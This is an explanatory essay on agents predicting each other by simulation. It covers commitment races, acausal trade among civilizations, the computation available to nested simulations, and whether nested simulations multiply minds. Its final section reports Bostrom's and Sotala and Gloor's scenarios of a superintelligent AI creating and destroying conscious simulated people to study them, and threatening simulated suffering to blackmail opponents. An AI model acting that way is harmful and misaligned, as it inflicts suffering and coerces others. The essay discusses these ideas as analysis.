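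*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes another of Slepnev's games, between a human and an agent that can simulate the human completely. Each writes a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each is paid their own number, and otherwise both get nothing. The human can write 9. The agent predicts this by simulating the human, and its best response is to write 1.

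In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that this gives agents a reason to commit quickly. He considered agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. They will threaten anyone who might give in, and will give in to any credible threat. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.

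"First" here refers to the order in which each agent learns about the other and makes its own decisions, not to clock time. When an agent decides, it adapts to whatever commitments it already knows about. An agent that commits before modeling the other can therefore avoid being pushed around, even if the other made its choice long ago.

But if both agents do this, both can end up with nothing, like two players who write 9. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two agents who each resolve, after a little thought, to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as an unfair demand, so when they learn about each other, they are locked into a war. Both would have gained from thinking longer, but each stood to gain more by committing early.

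The incentive to commit depends on the other agents. Suppose that a proportion *s* of the agents in Slepnev's game simulate their partner and adapt, while the rest write 5. Writing 5 always earns 5, while writing 9 earns 9*s* on average, so writing 9 does better only if more than five-ninths of agents adapt. If enough agents write 5 instead of adapting, the others therefore lose most of their reason to race to commit first.

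An agent can also simulate its partner without being exploited if it sometimes refuses unfair demands. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, has defended such a policy. When the agent finds that its partner has written 9, it writes 1 with 55% probability and otherwise writes a higher number, so that both get nothing. The partner can then expect 4.95, slightly less than the 5 it would have got by asking for half. The agents also lose less when they disagree about fairness. If the partner sincerely believes that it deserves 6, the agent need refuse only slightly more than one time in six.

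Refusals work on partners who predict them before choosing. A partner who has already committed to 9 without predicting them won't change its mind, and some agents may have committed precisely so that nobody could influence them. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, thinks the problem has no known solution even in theory. Kokotajlo is more hopeful, partly because agents that evolve or learn among others will usually have picked up some defenses against exploitation. He suggests that an agent could settle on a good way to bargain before thinking about what hostile agents might commit to.

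*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, argues that agents need not hurry to commit. According to the post, an agent has only two deadlines. It must commit before it learns the other agents' commitments by simulating them, and before it has used so much computation that they can no longer simulate it. Neither deadline is urgent for an agent with a lot of computing power. The post says that agents that win by committing very quickly are so simple that they are like rocks.

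The reply's point about haste is convincing, but going first is still an advantage. By the counting argument, two agents can't both finish simulating each other before they commit. At least one has to choose without seeing the other's choice, and each would prefer to be that one.

### Dealing with a whole population

An agent might avoid these problems by not modeling any particular partner. One way is to reason from similarity, as in Hofstadter's superrationality. Hofstadter assumed that equally rational players in the same position will reach the same conclusion, just as two good students get the same answer to an arithmetic problem. Most decision theorists would want more than this assumption, since clever people often disagree.

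In 2017, Oesterheld extended the idea to a universe, or many universes, with a vast number of agents, where a much weaker similarity might be enough. Suppose a million civilizations fall into 100 equal groups with different values. Each civilization can give up one unit of value, by its own values, to create three units in total for the other groups, by theirs. If every civilization does this, each group gives up 10,000 units in total and receives 30,000.

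Suppose that one civilization's decision to give raises the probability that each of the others gives by only one in 10,000. By its own values, the civilization then expects to gain 2 (20,000 divided by 10,000) and give up 1. With a single partner, the prediction has to be right more than two-thirds of the time, because the civilization's own contribution is no longer tiny compared with everyone else's combined. Giving for this reason makes sense only if the civilization cares about its values being realized anywhere, including places it can never see, and accepts its own choice as evidence about the choices of others.

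Nobody knows how to measure a similarity of one in 10,000, and it may not be spread evenly among civilizations. Those that think alike may also want the same things. If a civilization's choice gives it more than three times as much evidence about the group that shares its values as about the others, it should expect to lose by giving, because its group will give up more than it receives. The method also leaves out any agent whose decisions are unrelated to one's own. An agent can create a connection with such agents by simulating them and acting on what it sees them do.

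A civilization could instead simulate a few others and treat the rest as a population. Tom Davidson's post *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* suggests that such a trader would want to simulate our own world, because we may soon be able to make binding deals. A commenter pointed out that there are too many civilizations to simulate them all, so a trader has to base its trades on statistics from a sample. But then a civilization can collect what the others give without giving anything itself, because hardly any of them will have simulated it in particular. If enough civilizations do this, the trade breaks down.

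Davidson replied that if each civilization simulates a million others, then a million others, on average, are simulating it. He thought there could be a stable arrangement in which civilizations give only to those they have simulated, and only if they see them giving to the ones they simulate in turn. He wasn't sure whether civilizations could reach it. (He also suggested a way to guarantee that trade goes both ways by putting one's own universe into the simulations that simulated civilizations run.)

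Sample size need not weaken the incentive to give. Suppose that each civilization simulates *n* others and divides a gift worth 3 among those that pass. A civilization that gives is in *n* samples on average and receives 3/*n* from each, so it expects 3 whatever the value of *n*. A civilization that keeps what it has gets 1. If each civilization instead gave to everyone, in proportion to the average generosity of its sample, one civilization's selfishness would barely affect what it received, and keeping would be better.

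Davidson's arrangement still has a regress. To see whether B gives, A must simulate B examining C, and B's choice depends on whether C gives to D. This chain is as long as the one between two agents, but it runs outward through the population. A civilization could also give to everyone in its sample without checking any of them. It would pass the test without running any simulations, as CooperateBot does among FairBots. If many civilizations did this, selfish ones would benefit.

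A more basic problem is that distant agents may not know enough about each other to take a sample. A civilization can't observe the others, so it has to guess which ones are likely to exist and sample from those. Critics on LessWrong argue that the possibilities far outnumber the atoms in the visible universe, and that for every partner who would reward an action there may be another who would punish it. Davidson's calculation that a million others would simulate each civilization assumes that they all draw from roughly the same distribution. If most civilizations don't expect anything like B to exist, nobody simulates B, and B has no reason to give. The problem is less serious if traders only need to know what evolved or engineered minds commonly want, but nobody has worked out how accurately a civilization could estimate that from a single example.

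Critch argued in 2023 that a civilization would do better to ask what a great many others would value and provide that, since they could all reward it at once, than to focus on one-to-one trade. It could also ask which norms a reflective civilization would expect others to support. He thinks moral philosophers have long done roughly this when they ask what would follow if everyone who reflected on a norm in this way came to support it. Critch compares this circular-sounding question to Payor's lemma, which also looks circular but has a short proof.

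Critch's main candidates are norms about boundaries such as cell membranes, skin, fences and national borders. "Get my consent before you enter my home" seems more fundamental than "follow this season's fashions", and he suggests this is because the first is about a boundary. Boundaries are easy to notice even if you know nothing about a particular species, so many civilizations could think of the same norm. On a larger scale, civilizations might agree not to fill each other's surroundings with copies of themselves without consent. Critch doesn't argue for boundaries in detail, and he warns that people break these norms all the time, unlike laws of physics.

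Wei Dai asked why civilizations would settle on norms at all. Each could instead work out what it ultimately values, score every outcome accordingly, and merge its scores with everyone else's. They would then all pursue the same combined goal.

Critch replied that merging is risky and needs rules of its own. Suppose A and B merge their goals to divide 10 units of some resource, and each values every unit equally. If they maximize the sum of their values, B can get everything by claiming that each unit is worth ten times as much to it. If they maximize the product, each gets 5 whether or not B exaggerates. The parties therefore have to agree before merging on how to combine their goals and whose claims to accept, which Critch regards as a question about boundaries.

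The example supports his point that some agreement has to come before a merger, but it doesn't show that separate civilizations would reach the same one. Another reader of his essay expected the civilizations that expand most aggressively to end up with most of the resources. If so, the values that matter in any such trade would be largely theirs, and they might be the least interested in respecting other civilizations' boundaries.

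## How much computation can nested simulations use?

Nested simulations can't use more computation than the outermost computer performs. If A simulates B, and the simulated B builds a computer and simulates C on it, A's computer has to carry out every step of both simulations. B's computer exists only as part of A's calculation, so nesting divides A's computing power among more simulations without adding to it.

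The amount of computation that reaches deeper levels depends on the share, *f*, of its computation that each civilization uses to simulate others. We assume that *f* is the same for every civilization, real or simulated, and that nearly all the computation needed to simulate a civilization goes into simulating its computers. Nobody knows the true value of *f*, so the values below are illustrative and not based on any published estimate.

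A gives level 1 a share *f* of its computation. The civilizations at level 1 pass on a share *f* of what they get, so level 2 gets *f*² and level *n* gets *f*ⁿ. Each level's share includes the computation it passes to deeper levels. All the simulations together therefore use a share *f* of A's computation, and those deeper than level 1 use *f*², which is a share *f* of the simulation budget.

After passing on its share, each level uses the following part of A's computation for itself:

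| | *f* = 1% | *f* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **A itself** | 99% | 50% |
| **Level 1** | 0.99% | 25% |
| **Level 2** | 0.0099% | 12.5% |
| **Level 3** | 0.000099% | 6.25% |
| **All deeper levels** | 0.000001% | 6.25% |

When *f* is 1%, the levels below the first use 1% of the simulation budget. When *f* is 50%, they use half of it. When *f* is 99%, they use nearly all of it, and 90% of A's computation takes place at level 10 or deeper.

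The proportion of A's simulation computation that goes to deeper levels depends only on the share of computation that the simulated civilizations use for their own simulations. If A used 80% of its computation for simulations but the civilizations inside them used 1% of theirs, the deeper levels would still use only 1% of the computation A uses for simulations.

The number of simulations can grow quickly even though the budget doesn't. Suppose that *f* is 1% and each civilization simulates a thousand others. Level 1 then has a thousand simulations, each with one hundred-thousandth of A's computation, and level 2 has a million, each with one ten-billionth. In the three-player games, the programs might never finish when the branching number was above 1, because every copy ran in full, however deep it was. With a fixed budget, the copies have to become smaller, slower or less detailed.

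If nested simulations only become slower, the delays build up fast. Suppose A simulates one civilization exactly like itself, which simulates another, and so on. When *f* is 1%, A needs 100 years to simulate one year at level 1, 10,000 years at level 2 and a million at level 3. If A ran the simulation for 14 billion years, roughly the age of our universe, less than half a second would have passed at level 9. With *f* at 50%, the same would be true of level 60.

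Simulation also has overhead. If a computer needs *s* steps to simulate one step of another, the shares in the table stay the same, but each level computes less with its share. Level 1 takes *f*/*s* times as many steps of its own as A does, and level 2 takes (*f*/*s*)² times as many. With *f* at 50% and *s* at 10, level 1 takes 5% as many steps as A and level 2 takes 0.25% as many. Level 2 and deeper then account for 5% of all simulated civilizations' steps, compared with half when there is no overhead.

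### Civilizations with and without large computers

A civilization that has no large computers takes much less computation to simulate, and it can't run simulations of its own. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the computation needed to simulate the whole mental history of humankind by multiplying 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for each brain. The lower figure for a brain comes from scaling up the computation done by a piece of the retina, and higher ones from the number of synapses and how often they fire.

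Bostrom estimated that simulating humanity's mental history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. His inputs actually multiply to about 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷, but he said that even an error of several orders of magnitude would matter little to his argument. He cites a rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second. At that speed, the simulation would take at most a millionth of a second by his total, or 15 millionths by the corrected one.

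Simulating people's surroundings adds little computation. Each person's senses take in perhaps 10⁸ bits per second, and simulating that input takes negligible computation compared with simulating the brain. A simulator could leave out the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in a highly compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looks.

Bostrom made an exception for computers, because people build them so that unseen microscopic events produce results they can check. He thought a simulation might need to represent computers continuously, down to their logic elements. An advanced simulator could easily simulate our present machines, but he added in a footnote that simulating machines might eventually take more computation than simulating nervous systems.

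That could happen well before a civilization turns a planet into a computer. Bostrom mentions a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a machine the size of a sugar cube, not counting its cooling and power supply, that would perform 10²¹ instructions a second. If one instruction counts as one operation, between 800 and 800,000 of these machines would match the computing power of eight billion human brains.

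If the simulated civilization builds its own planet-sized computer, A needs at least 10⁴² operations to reproduce each second of that computer's work without a shortcut. That is nearly 70,000 times the higher estimate for all of humanity's mental history. If A has only one planet-sized computer, it can't run the simulation at full speed, even if it does nothing else.

Bostrom calls a civilization "posthuman" when it has developed most of the technology that physical laws and material limits allow. He says that simulating even one posthuman civilization might be "prohibitively expensive", and that if it is, we should expect anyone who is simulating us to end the simulation when we are about to become posthuman. He also considers the computation required a reason to doubt that there are many levels of simulation.

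The conclusion depends on whether the simulator is limited in speed or in total operations. If speed is the limit, the simulator could run the simulation more slowly, and the people inside would have no way to notice. Slowing down doesn't help if total operations are the limit, because the simulation still needs the same number.

If simulators do stop at that point, simulations have a nesting depth of 1, since nobody inside them has the computing power to simulate a civilization. Stopping there may be enough for a trader who only wants to know what kind of civilization B will become. *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* lists what such a trader would look for: who ends up with power, what they value and whether they want to trade. But if B's gift depends on what B finds when it simulates A, A most needs to see what happens after B has built its computers.

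### Leaving out the inner levels

A simulator that wants to see this later period could try to avoid computing what the simulated computers do. If several simulated civilizations run identical simulations, the simulator can run one and reuse the result (memoization). Separate simulators in the same universe could also share results. Davidson expects traders to buy information from neighbors who simulate civilizations for entertainment, and to run fewer simulations of their own. A commenter replied that entertainers might run an event ten times and keep the most exciting outcome, which would make their results less useful to traders.

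The simulator could also make up the results of a nested simulation. If A is simulating B and B is simulating C, A could leave C out and show B a plausible report of what C did, much as Bostrom's simulators fill in what someone sees through a microscope. B can't compare the report with the real C, but it could rerun parts of the simulation and look for inconsistencies.

Bostrom suggests that a simulator could fix mistakes of this kind by editing the minds of anyone who noticed, or by going back a few seconds and running that part differently. Editing B's mind would defeat the purpose for trader A, because A would be studying a B that it had altered. A made-up report also has to match what the real B would find, or the simulated B will respond to the wrong news. So A still has to predict C, though perhaps much more crudely.

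Davidson proposed inserting one's own world as a way to make trade go both ways, and the idea could also save computation. When the simulated B starts to simulate another civilization, A puts itself in that civilization's place. A's history has already happened, so A can feed B a record of it instead of computing an inner A, which would contain an inner B, and so on.

The record wouldn't include A's choice, which is the part B cares about most, because A is waiting to see what B does before choosing. A could decide first and let B see the decision, but then A wouldn't be responding to B. Or A could show B a rule, such as "A will give if B gives", and let B respond to the rule, much as programs that read each other's code do. B would then need to be able to tell that A will follow the rule. A record also wouldn't show B what A would have done in other circumstances. To answer that, A would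 have to run the inner simulation after all.

Another problem is that the real B may never simulate A. With Davidson's method, A learns how B treats a civilization that B is simulating, but a gift from the simulated B is worth nothing to A unless the real B gives too. The real B has a reason to give if it can't tell whether it is real and would therefore treat every civilization it simulates as though that civilization might be simulating it. Davidson makes his suggestion in a single sentence of a discussion and doesn't work out these steps.

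### A universe that simulates itself

Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proved that under two assumptions, a computer can simulate the whole universe it belongs to. The budget argument seems to rule this out, since the computer would have to simulate itself along with everything else. The proof assumes that a Turing machine could calculate the universe's future from its present state, and that the universe contains a computer that can run any program, with a memory that can grow by any finite amount as often as necessary. "Universe" can also mean an isolated region, described in limited detail, so the result could apply to a single civilization and its surroundings.

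Suppose someone wants a computer to predict the state of the universe one hour from now. That state depends partly on which program the computer is running, so the program has to predict a universe in which it is running. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. For any computable rule that takes a program's text and some further input, there is a program that applies the rule to its own text and that input. The program doesn't have to contain a complete copy of itself, just as CliqueBot didn't when it compared its own code with its opponent's.

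Wolpert also proved that the simulation always finishes later than the moment it simulates. Suppose a computer simulated the universe an hour ahead and finished within the hour. At the end of the hour, its memory would hold a complete description of the universe at that moment. But the memory is part of the universe, so it would have to hold a description of its own contents plus everything else, which would not fit. The computer must therefore still be calculating when the hour ends, and the finished result will describe it partway through the calculation.

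One of Wolpert's examples shows that a program can simulate the universe it is part of without running nested copies of itself. The program reads in the state of the world outside, cuts itself off from that world, and simulates it up to the moment when it finished reading. It then combines the result with a stored record of its own state at that moment to get the state of the whole universe. It does the same for the moment when it finished that calculation, and so on.

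If reading takes one hour and simulating each hour of the outside world takes two, the program has the state of the universe at hour 1 by hour 3, the state at hour 3 by hour 7, and the state at hour 7 by hour 15. It falls further behind each time and skips most of the moments in between. Wolpert regards methods of this kind as a mild form of cheating, because the program stores its own past instead of simulating it.

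Wolpert uses his result to argue against the claim that each level of simulation must be computationally weaker than the one above, so that there is a deepest level whose inhabitants can't simulate anyone. In a universe that simulates itself, the inner universe is identical to the outer one, so it can't be weaker. This doesn't conflict with the budget argument, because Wolpert is comparing what computers can calculate with as much time and memory as they need. He says that the levels evolve at different speeds. By any given date, the outermost computer has taken a finite number of steps, and the inner levels have to share them.

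We don't know how much slower each level has to be. Wolpert proves that there must be a delay, but leaves open what the shortest possible delay is and how it depends on the universe's size and laws, so his result doesn't give a value for *f* or for the slowdown factor *s*.

The delay also prevents two civilizations from using Wolpert's result to predict each other before they choose. Wolpert shows that if A can simulate B and B can simulate C, then A can simulate C. When C is A, A simulates itself through B, so it sees what its inner copy does only after it has done the same thing. Wolpert's lemma and the step-counting argument about mutual simulation both rule out exact predictions that arrive in time.

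Wolpert doesn't try to settle whether physics allows a computer like this in our universe. He notes that the expansion and fate of the universe might rule out the unlimited memory he assumes, and that self-simulation might fail at the quantum level because an unknown quantum state can't be copied exactly. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued in 2025, from physical limits on information and energy, that a universe like ours can't simulate a similar one. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a post by people who published a reply to Vazza, objects that this doesn't address Bostrom's basic premise. Bostrom had already called simulating the entire universe down to the quantum level "obviously infeasible" without radically new physics. His argument requires only a simulation detailed enough to keep the people inside from noticing anything odd.

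### Unlimited computation

The outermost universe, which Bostrom calls the basement, may have different physical laws from ours, so the limits we know might not apply there. Even under known physics, the limit for a one-kilogram computer is 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, according to a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd. That is 500 million times the figure Bostrom used for a computer with the mass of a planet.

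More computing power doesn't change the shares. If the basement computer took a million times as many steps, every level would get a million times as many, and at an *f* of 1% the levels below the first would still use a hundredth of the steps devoted to simulation. But more computing power could change what simulators are willing to run. If they had enough to spare for simulating a posthuman civilization, they would have less reason to stop a simulation when its inhabitants began to build large computers. The deeper levels get nothing if every simulation ends at that point, but they would get their share *f* if the simulations continued.

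"Unlimited" might mean that the basement computer never runs out of time or memory, although at any moment it has taken only a finite number of steps. The shares then hold at every moment, even as the total grows. Even a simulation that needs a million years for each year of history will eventually reach any given date.

It might instead mean that the computer can take infinitely many steps in a finite time, which no Turing machine can do and which Wolpert leaves out of his analysis. Then the budget argument fails, because 1% of infinitely many steps is still infinitely many, and every level could have as many steps as the first. It also wouldn't be clear what it means for the deeper levels to use 1% of the total. One whole number in every hundred is a multiple of 100, but there are as many multiples of 100 as whole numbers, since each number can be paired with the one a hundred times as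 large.

Even an infinite computer wouldn't necessarily give an answer. If two programs each simulate the other and copy its move, the computer could run every simulation in the endless chain, but no innermost program would choose first, so nothing would determine whether they cooperate or defect.

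## Would nested simulations multiply the number of minds?

If a detailed enough model of a person contains a mind, which can be happy or suffer as the person could, then any full simulation of a civilization creates minds at depth 1. Nesting adds minds at depth 2 and below, such as the people of civilization A when a simulated civilization B runs a simulation of A. Not everyone accepts that such a model would contain a mind, and models this detailed may never be possible. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, puts the probability that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible at about 60%, provided that nothing halts technological progress over the next century.

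### Why nesting might add a great many minds

The number of simulations can grow enormously over a few levels. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, quotes a calculation by Jenkins in which each simulation contains a million more. After 16 levels there would be 10⁹⁶ simulations, ten thousand times the number of bits that Seth Lloyd estimated the universe has available for computation.

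Two civilizations alone could produce this kind of growth. If B's choice is partly random, A needs about 400 runs of B to estimate the odds to within 5 percentage points. If each simulated civilization also runs the other 400 times, there are 400 runs at level 1, 160,000 at level 2 and 64 million at level 3.

The minds themselves may need only a small part of a computer's resources. A simulator can leave out most of the people as well as most of their surroundings. Tomasik calls a simulation "solipsish" if it contains only a few people, in a small area and for a short time. In an example he takes from the economist Robin Hanson, a simulated party contains the guests and perhaps a few people visible from the building. If a guest leaves to wander the city, the computer can erase the party and fill in the people on the next street.

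Even a tiny share of a very large computer could support a vast number of such minds. If every civilization uses 1% of its computation for simulations, level 3 gets about a millionth of A's computation. If A's computer performs 10⁴² operations a second, level 3 gets about 10³⁶ of them. If each brain needs 10¹⁷ operations a second, the higher of Bostrom's 2003 estimates, level 3 could run 10¹⁹ brains at once, more than a billion times the number of people alive today.

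### Why nesting might add almost nothing

In the same example, level 1 could run about 10²³ brains, ten thousand times as many as level 3. If every mind takes the same amount of computation, the levels below the first together contain only 1% of the simulated minds. Adding partners, levels or reruns doesn't change this, because they all have to share the same total computation.

Tomasik also argues from a fixed budget, and compares nested simulations to Russian dolls, which have less and less space inside. He guesses that a civilization would use something like 1% of its computing power, the same share as in the example, to simulate the distant future of other civilizations, when they could run simulations of their own.

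Jenkins's 10⁹⁶ simulations couldn't all exist on one machine. Jenkins used the figure to argue that simulators would probably end a simulation before its inhabitants could run many of their own, in which case there would be hardly any nested minds.

A civilization that simulates others in order to trade may not need most of its computing budget. A simulates B to find out whether B will give, and the people at level 2 are useful to A only if they change B's choice. Where errors shrink from level to level, A can replace those people with a rough estimate. Running 400 copies at every level would then be wasteful, because small errors in the odds at level 3 would hardly affect A's decision. If A can prove what B will do, or solve for an equilibrium, it may not need to simulate anyone.

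### A small share of the computation can hold most of the minds

An agent's computing budget limits its total computation but doesn't by itself limit the number of minds it simulates. If the agent uses cruder models at deeper levels, and those models still contain minds, each of those minds takes less computation, so the same budget could support more of them.

For example, A might simulate the people at level 1 in fine detail, using 10¹⁷ operations a second for each brain, and the people in nested simulations with a coarser model that uses 10¹⁴. These are the two ends of Bostrom's range. Level 1 gets 99% of the computation A uses for simulations, and the nested simulations get 1%. But each unit of computation supports a thousand times as many minds in the nested simulations, so there are 1,000 nested minds for every 99 at level 1, or 91% of the total.

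If a share *f* of the simulation budget goes to levels below level 1, those levels contain most of the minds when each unit of their computation supports more than (1 − *f*)/*f* times as many minds as a unit at level 1. The threshold is 99 times when *f* is 1% and 9 times when *f* is 10%.

Nested simulations could multiply the number of minds even if every mind takes the same amount of computation. Most of the computation at level 1 might support no minds because an advanced civilization's computers do mostly mindless work. If those computers also simulate earlier societies, nearly all the computation in those simulations could go into simulating brains.

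Nested models can't keep getting cruder and still contain minds. If a mind needs some minimum amount of computation, the number of nested minds can't exceed the computation available for nested models divided by that minimum, though nobody knows what the minimum is.

Simpler minds may also have less experience. Tomasik measures computation by the sentience it contains, which he defines as the morally relevant complexity of mental life. To illustrate, he gives a human 1 unit and a fly 0.01. If the coarse minds in the example had a thousandth of the sentience of the detailed ones, nested simulations would again account for 1% of the total. If they had a hundredth, the share would be about 9%.

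### What each method would run

The budget sets the maximum number of nested minds, but the agents might create far fewer, depending on how they end the regress. The table assumes that two agents predict each other and that a full run of an agent contains minds.

| How A ends the regress | What A runs | What nesting adds |
|---|---|---|
| **Solving for an equilibrium** | A calculation with both sides' payoffs | Nothing |
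| **Proof** | A search for a proof about B's code | Nothing |
| **Random stopping, ε = 0.01** | 99 runs on average | About 98 runs |
| **Random stopping with a shared list and stored results, in round 100** | 198 runs | Nothing |
| **Fixed depth of *k* levels** | *k* runs, if each run starts one more | *k* − 1 runs |
| **Cruder models at deeper levels** | One full run and some rough estimates | Little or nothing |

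To find the odds for Holmes and Moriarty, we needed only four numbers. If A and B were real civilizations, A would have to find out how B responds to different expectations about A. A could simulate B several times, each time telling B how likely A is to give and having B report how likely B is to give. If small changes in the number B receives lead to small changes in its response, each run lets A halve the range that contains a fixed point, so 20 runs locate it to within a millionth. This might create 20 copies of B's people, but none of them would be nested, because B receives a number instead of simulating A.

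A program that uses the shared list of Cooper and colleagues avoids all nested runs if it stores its results (memoization). In round 100 of a two-player game, it runs 198 simulations, one for each player in each of the 99 earlier rounds. It would have started all 198 directly anyway, so it can look up the result of any nested simulation instead of running it again.

Agents that stop at random without a shared list can't simply reuse results. But if they can use Oesterheld's shortcut and analyze the programs before running them, they need at most five computations instead of the chain of 99 runs.

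Even if the depth of nesting is fixed, the number of models can become very large when A is unsure which version of B it faces. But each model would then get so little computation that it might be only a few lines of probabilities, with no mind in it.

### Can a proof amount to a simulation?

Some proofs come very close to simulation. To prove that a program cooperates after a million steps, a mathematician could write a million lines, each giving the program's state after one more step. Writing this proof means working out every state in order, just as running the program does. If running the program creates a mind, writing the proof presumably does too.

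It is less clear whether someone who checks a finished proof also runs the program. *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) discusses what a physical system has to do to carry out a computation. Going through the right states by chance may not be enough, because the system's parts would also have to respond correctly if the inputs were different. Bostrom's examples are circuits, but the same test works for proofs. If the writer of the long proof had put a different state on line 500, the later lines would have been different. But if someone altered line 500 of the finished proof, the checker would only report a mistake, and line 501 would not change. By this test, the writer runs the program and the checker doesn't.

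A program that searches for proofs in alphabetical order could eventually produce all million lines by accident. But the search order would determine each string, not the previous state of the program the proof is about. This resembles a case Bostrom describes, in which chance patterns mimic a computation without carrying it out.

The proof that two FairBots cooperate has only a few lines, and none of them gives the state of either program at any moment, so nothing in the proof corresponds to a mind's successive thoughts. Nothing in the odds for Holmes and Moriarty does either.

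Whether a proof about a civilization could be this short depends on what is being proved. Proving "B's program gives if it can prove that A gives" doesn't require working out what B's people are thinking. Proving "B's people will vote to give" might, and then the shortest way to reach a proof could include something like a simulation of the voters.

### Modeling a decision without the people

A civilization's choice may not depend on everyone in it. If B's eight billion people vote on a trade, A might need to model all of them or a good sample. If a council of 1,000 people decides, A can model only those 1,000. If B lets a simple program decide, A may be able to predict the choice without modeling anyone.

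A might still have to simulate B's history to find out who is on the council and what they want. If A simulates that history in full, it creates billions of minds at depth 1. But at deeper levels it only has to simulate the decisions, because it can take its own history from its records and reuse the history of B it has already computed.

Suppose B's history contains 100 billion people, and A then runs a chain of 99 decisions by councils of 1,000. The chain adds 99,000 short simulations of council members, about one for every million people in the history. The number added is no longer small if the inner agents are unsure about their partners and have to simulate many possible histories.

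A simulation that leaves out the people might still contain a mind, because the decision procedure might itself be a mind or have parts that can suffer. Sotala and Gloor (2017) call such parts "suffering subroutines". The simpler the algorithms that can suffer, the more likely an indifferent designer is to create large numbers of them by accident. If even a short calculation about a trade could suffer, a long chain of decisions would matter much more than the comparison with B's history suggests.

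### Ninety-nine runs or three experiences?

If A runs the whole chain with ε = 0.01, about half of the 99 runs are copies of B and half are copies of A. Nearly all the copies of B have the same thoughts. Each considers the trade, draws a random number, waits for a simulated A, learns that A cooperated, and cooperates. The copies of A do the same with the roles reversed, and only the innermost agent acts without waiting. So there may be 99 experiences, or only about three if identical experiences count as one.

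According to the view Bostrom calls Duplication, two identical brains produce two streams of experience that feel exactly alike, while according to Unification they produce only one. Duplication implies that the chain contains 99 sets of experiences. Unification implies about three, and hardly any of them would be new, because they are almost the same as the experiences of the real A and B.

Bostrom defends Duplication, partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, so the pain would be no reason to object to the copying. Unification would also imply that in an infinite universe nobody could ever cause pain or pleasure, because random processes would produce every possible state of a human brain somewhere, whatever anybody did. Bostrom thinks we should reject any view with this implication.

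He also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn from observation. If the background radiation of space has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, most astronomers who measure it will read 2.7, and a few will read 3.1 because something has misled them. In a universe that contains every possible experience, Unification would count each experience once, so a reading of 3.1 would be as common as a reading of 2.7. An astronomer's reading would then be little evidence of the true temperature.

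The only explicit defense of Unification that Bostrom found was by Arnold Zuboff, who imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Someone swaps matching small parts of the brains, one pair at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of these brains, you end up at the other end of the table, although there was no moment when you moved. Zuboff concluded that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that there can be two streams of experience throughout, whichever brain is yours.

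One could also accept that there are 99 experiences and still think that they don't matter 99 times as much as one. A participant in the online discussion *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* raised this as a separate reason for caring less about extra copies.

Unification reduces the count only if the copies are exact. If the people in the simulations can see the random numbers, one copy of B sees 0.27 and another sees 0.88, so their experiences differ and Unification doesn't merge them. Tomasik expects such small differences between most simulations. Someone who wants to discount copies would therefore have to discount near-copies too, and decide how similar they must be.

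Under Duplication, the count depends on how the computer carries out its computation. Bostrom imagines splitting a computer that runs one mind into two by placing insulation along the middle of every wire and component. There is one mind before the split and two afterward, because each half can now respond to its inputs independently. Doubling each component doesn't create a second mind if the signals merge again after every step, since a single component does too little to have an experience. Splitting a larger part of the computer for a while duplicates only part of the experience.

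By this reasoning, two nested simulations that share one computation until the council meets would contain one set of minds before the meeting and two during it. Looking up a stored result wouldn't create a mind, because nothing in the lookup could respond to different inputs as a person would. So even someone who is sure of Duplication needs to know how A's software works before deciding whether the chain has 99 sets of experiences or five. Bostrom argues that the number of minds may not be a whole number if the components are unreliable or partly separated.

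### Do nested minds count for less?

Tomasik reports, without endorsing it, a proposal to give beings less moral weight if they are harder to locate. The weight depends on the length of the shortest program that picks out a being from everything that exists. For a person on the original Earth, such a program might specify the planet and the order of birth. For a simulated copy of that person, the program would also have to specify which computer and which simulation.

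The usual way to turn length into weight is to halve the weight for every extra binary digit. Suppose it takes 20 digits to locate a civilization's simulating computer and 10 more to pick out one of its 1,024 simulations. Each simulated person then has about a billionth of the weight of someone in the outer world, and all 1,024 copies together have about a millionth. At level 2, there are about a million copies of each person, with a combined weight of about a trillionth. The 10 digits cancel the growth in the number of copies, and the other 20 reduce the total at every level.

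Tomasik points out that a rule giving less weight to minds that are harder to find would also reduce the weight of many other beings in the far future. It is hard to see why a person's pain should matter less because that person is difficult to find. The rule also doesn't always favor the outer world, since the first simulation a civilization ever ran might be easier to pick out than a particular person in a real crowd.

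Some people in online debates similarly argue that an agent that prefers simple explanations should doubt that it lives in a nested world, because that explanation requires describing an outer world and then locating a simulation within it. Critics reply that pointing to a computer on a distant planet takes no more information than pointing to Earth. Defenders answer that simulators could choose among a vast number of possible simulations, so specifying which one they ran also takes information.

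Other critics estimate the odds by counting cases. If half of all civilizations suffer some disaster, and each of the others simulates two such disasters, there are two simulated disasters for every real one. Someone living through a disaster would then have a two-thirds chance of being in a simulation. The debate didn't settle which method is right. The choice of method affects how confident an agent should be about its own position, but not how many minds a chain of 99 detailed runs contains.

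### Suffering in strategic simulations

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses an artificial intelligence that simulates people in enough detail to make them conscious, puts them in various situations to study human psychology, and then destroys them. He calls this kind of harm "mind crime".

Sotala and Gloor add strategic reasons for running such simulations. A superintelligent system might simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate whether it will meet other civilizations, and in doing so repeat the suffering of wild animals. It might also mistreat minds, or threaten to, to blackmail an opponent who cares about suffering. In the blackmail case, the suffering is a means of coercion rather than a by-product of prediction, so predicting with less computation wouldn't prevent it.

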